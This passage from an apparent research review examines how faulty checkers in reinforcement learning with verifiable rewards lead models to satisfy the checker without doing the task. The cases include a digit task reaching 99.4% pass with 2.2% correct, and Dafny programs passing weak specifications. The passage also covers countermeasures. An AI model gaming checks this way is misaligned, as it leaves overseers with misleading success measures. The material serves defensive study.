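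False rejects do almost no harm in the same setting. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem changed accuracy by 0.03 points, as long as enough remained to fill the training set. Quadrupling the number of samples per problem added 1.6 points when programs had to pass every test, but had no measurable effect when the filter accepted partly correct ones.

This tolerance of false rejects depends on ignoring rejected outputs during training. When Zhou and colleagues switched to GRPO, false rejects pushed the model away from correct programs. DPO also trains on rejected outputs, so it probably has the same weakness.

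### Training and selecting with the same faulty checker

A developer can also use a checker to choose which of several outputs to submit. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) compared this kind of selection with training, using a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. For selection, the initial model wrote 32 solutions to each of 512 questions. For training, GRPO ran for 80 steps with scores from the same checker, and a correct checker measured the result.

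| Checker | Accuracy when selecting from 32 solutions | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 18.3% |
| Correct | 77.2% | 44.4% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% | 42.1% and 45.9% |
| Output format only | 21.3% | 26.0% and 22.5% |

The columns use different questions, so results are best compared within each column. Reversing 10% of verdicts removed 43% of the gain from selection but caused no loss that Hou could measure in the gain from training. The false-accept formula explains the loss in selection. On a question that the model solves 10% of the time, this checker passes equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, so a solution chosen from those that pass is correct only half the time. Training averages over thousands of scores, so random errors partly cancel.

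GRPO's normalisation does not exactly cancel the shrinkage in the signal, although Hou argues that it does. When half the outputs are correct, reversing 10% of verdicts leaves the standard deviation at 0.5, so the normalised signal still shrinks by a fifth. The optimiser also rescales updates, which may offset some of this shrinkage. The training comparison has only two runs for each faulty checker and one for the correct checker.

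The format check failed in both uses. Training raised the share of correctly formatted outputs to 97% but produced less than a third of the possible gain in accuracy. Averaging cannot correct for a checker that consistently rewards the wrong outputs.

### When scores rise and correctness falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse how accepted errors spread during training. They assume the checker passes every correct output. If p is the pass rate and q is the share of passing outputs that are wrong, the probability of a correct output is p(1 − q). This probability falls even as the pass rate rises if q rises fast enough.

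Write g_C, g_E and g_R for the average of ∇log π(y) over correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs. Under idealised gradient training, q grows exactly when

(g_E − g_C)·(g_C − g_R) + q · |g_E − g_C|² > 0.

The first term is positive when learning to prefer correct outputs over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct outputs. The second is never negative and grows with q if the gradients stay the same, so accepted errors can reinforce their own growth. In a small simulation, correctness improved when 10% of the initial passes were wrong, improved and then declined when 30% were wrong, and declined throughout when half were wrong.

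Moya and colleagues then trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker read only the last two digits, and each prompt included a wrong answer that would pass. Supervised training first taught the model a mixture of 30% correct outputs, 30% wrong outputs that the checker accepted, and 40% outputs that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

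This shows the central safety problem, which is that a model can learn to reliably satisfy the checker without doing the intended task. Measured with the faulty checker, pass^4 would be at least 97.6%. Higher reliability is harmful in this case, because the model makes the same kind of mistake almost every time while the usual measurements show success. The experiment does not show how often models discover such errors on their own, because the researchers taught them to this model beforehand.

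Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from the training record alone whether the checker accepted wrong outputs, because the outputs, scores and gradients would be identical if every accepted output were correct. Detecting these errors requires outside information about correctness, such as a person's judgement of some of the outputs.

### Verified programs that miss the task

Formal verification rules out many false accepts, but only relative to a written specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets its specification. Tan counts a program as a raw success if the verifier accepts it, and as a strict success if it also leaves the original specification intact and avoids features that bypass the proof.

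The first run used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and problems adapted from APPS. Programs that passed verification scored 1, and programs that only compiled scored 0.1. The average score on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, but this overstated progress even though the scoring already enforced the strict conditions. Tan read a small sample of outputs and found that some specifications required much less than the task description and others already contained the solution, so a program could achieve strict success without solving the intended problem.

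Tan then had a language model rate the specifications in a larger collection of 2,334 problems on how faithful, revealing and difficult they were, and kept 1,149 problems. In a new run on these, the held-out score peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The lower scores partly reflect harder problems, so they do not measure how much of the first result was spurious. With better specifications, fewer problems had mixed results, so GRPO also had less to learn from. A later run verified 31.1% of the filtered problems, but it used a larger model and allowed four attempts with feedback.

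The danger is greater when the model also writes the specification. *Re:Form* (2025) found that rewarding only verification raised the share of Dafny outputs that verified, while the quality of their specifications fell. Adding a stricter reward substantially improved specification quality and slightly reduced the verification rate.

### Countermeasures

Stricter checks are the most direct remedy. Gupta and Joshi describe one audit in which repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false accepts. Stricter checks also create more false rejects, which matter when training uses rejected outputs as losers. A preference trainer could limit both errors by choosing winners that pass a strict check and losers that fail a lenient one, and leaving out the rest. None of these studies tested this.

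Using several checkers helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose two independent checkers each pass 1% of wrong outputs, and a winner must pass both. At a true success rate of 0.001, the share of passing outputs that are wrong falls from 91% with one checker to 9% with two. If both checkers make the same mistakes, it stays at 91%. Language-model judges often make the same mistakes, and one study in the review estimates that nine of them provide only about two independent votes.

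Checking the reasoning can remove solutions that reach the right answer by luck. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, a program recalculated the arithmetic, looked for contradictory values and rejected impossible quantities such as negative counts. These checks excluded 34% of solutions with correct answers. After five rounds of training on GSM8K, accuracy on MATH-500, which was outside the training set, had risen from 45.5% to 51.2%, compared with 46.2% when only the answer was checked. However, a solution passes the arithmetic test if the program finds no calculation it can read. *Sequent-Prover* tests whether a program represents the problem, which serves a similar purpose.

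A learned grader can score reasoning that no fixed rule covers, but using one brings back reward hacking. In one case that Gupta and Joshi report, 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared when researchers reworded the model's solutions.

Developers also need to evaluate models with criteria that aren't used in training. Hou at first evaluated the format-only runs with the same score used to train them, and they appeared almost perfect at every step. A separate, correct checker showed that the models had learned little.

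Audits can also guide training. Moya and colleagues labeled some accepted outputs as correct or incorrect and used the labels to make known errors less probable. They removed the part of this update that would change the overall pass rate. Because every passing output is either correct or an accepted error, any probability the update takes from the errors goes to correct outputs. In the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted output and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

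Occasional correct scores were less effective in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. Where the faulty checker had only made learning stall, using a perfect checker at every tenth step let the model keep learning, but more slowly than with correct scores throughout. Preventing collapse required the perfect checker at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded. One likely reason for the difference is that Moya and colleagues' correction specifically targets accepted errors, while occasional correct scores can be counteracted by the faulty scores in between.
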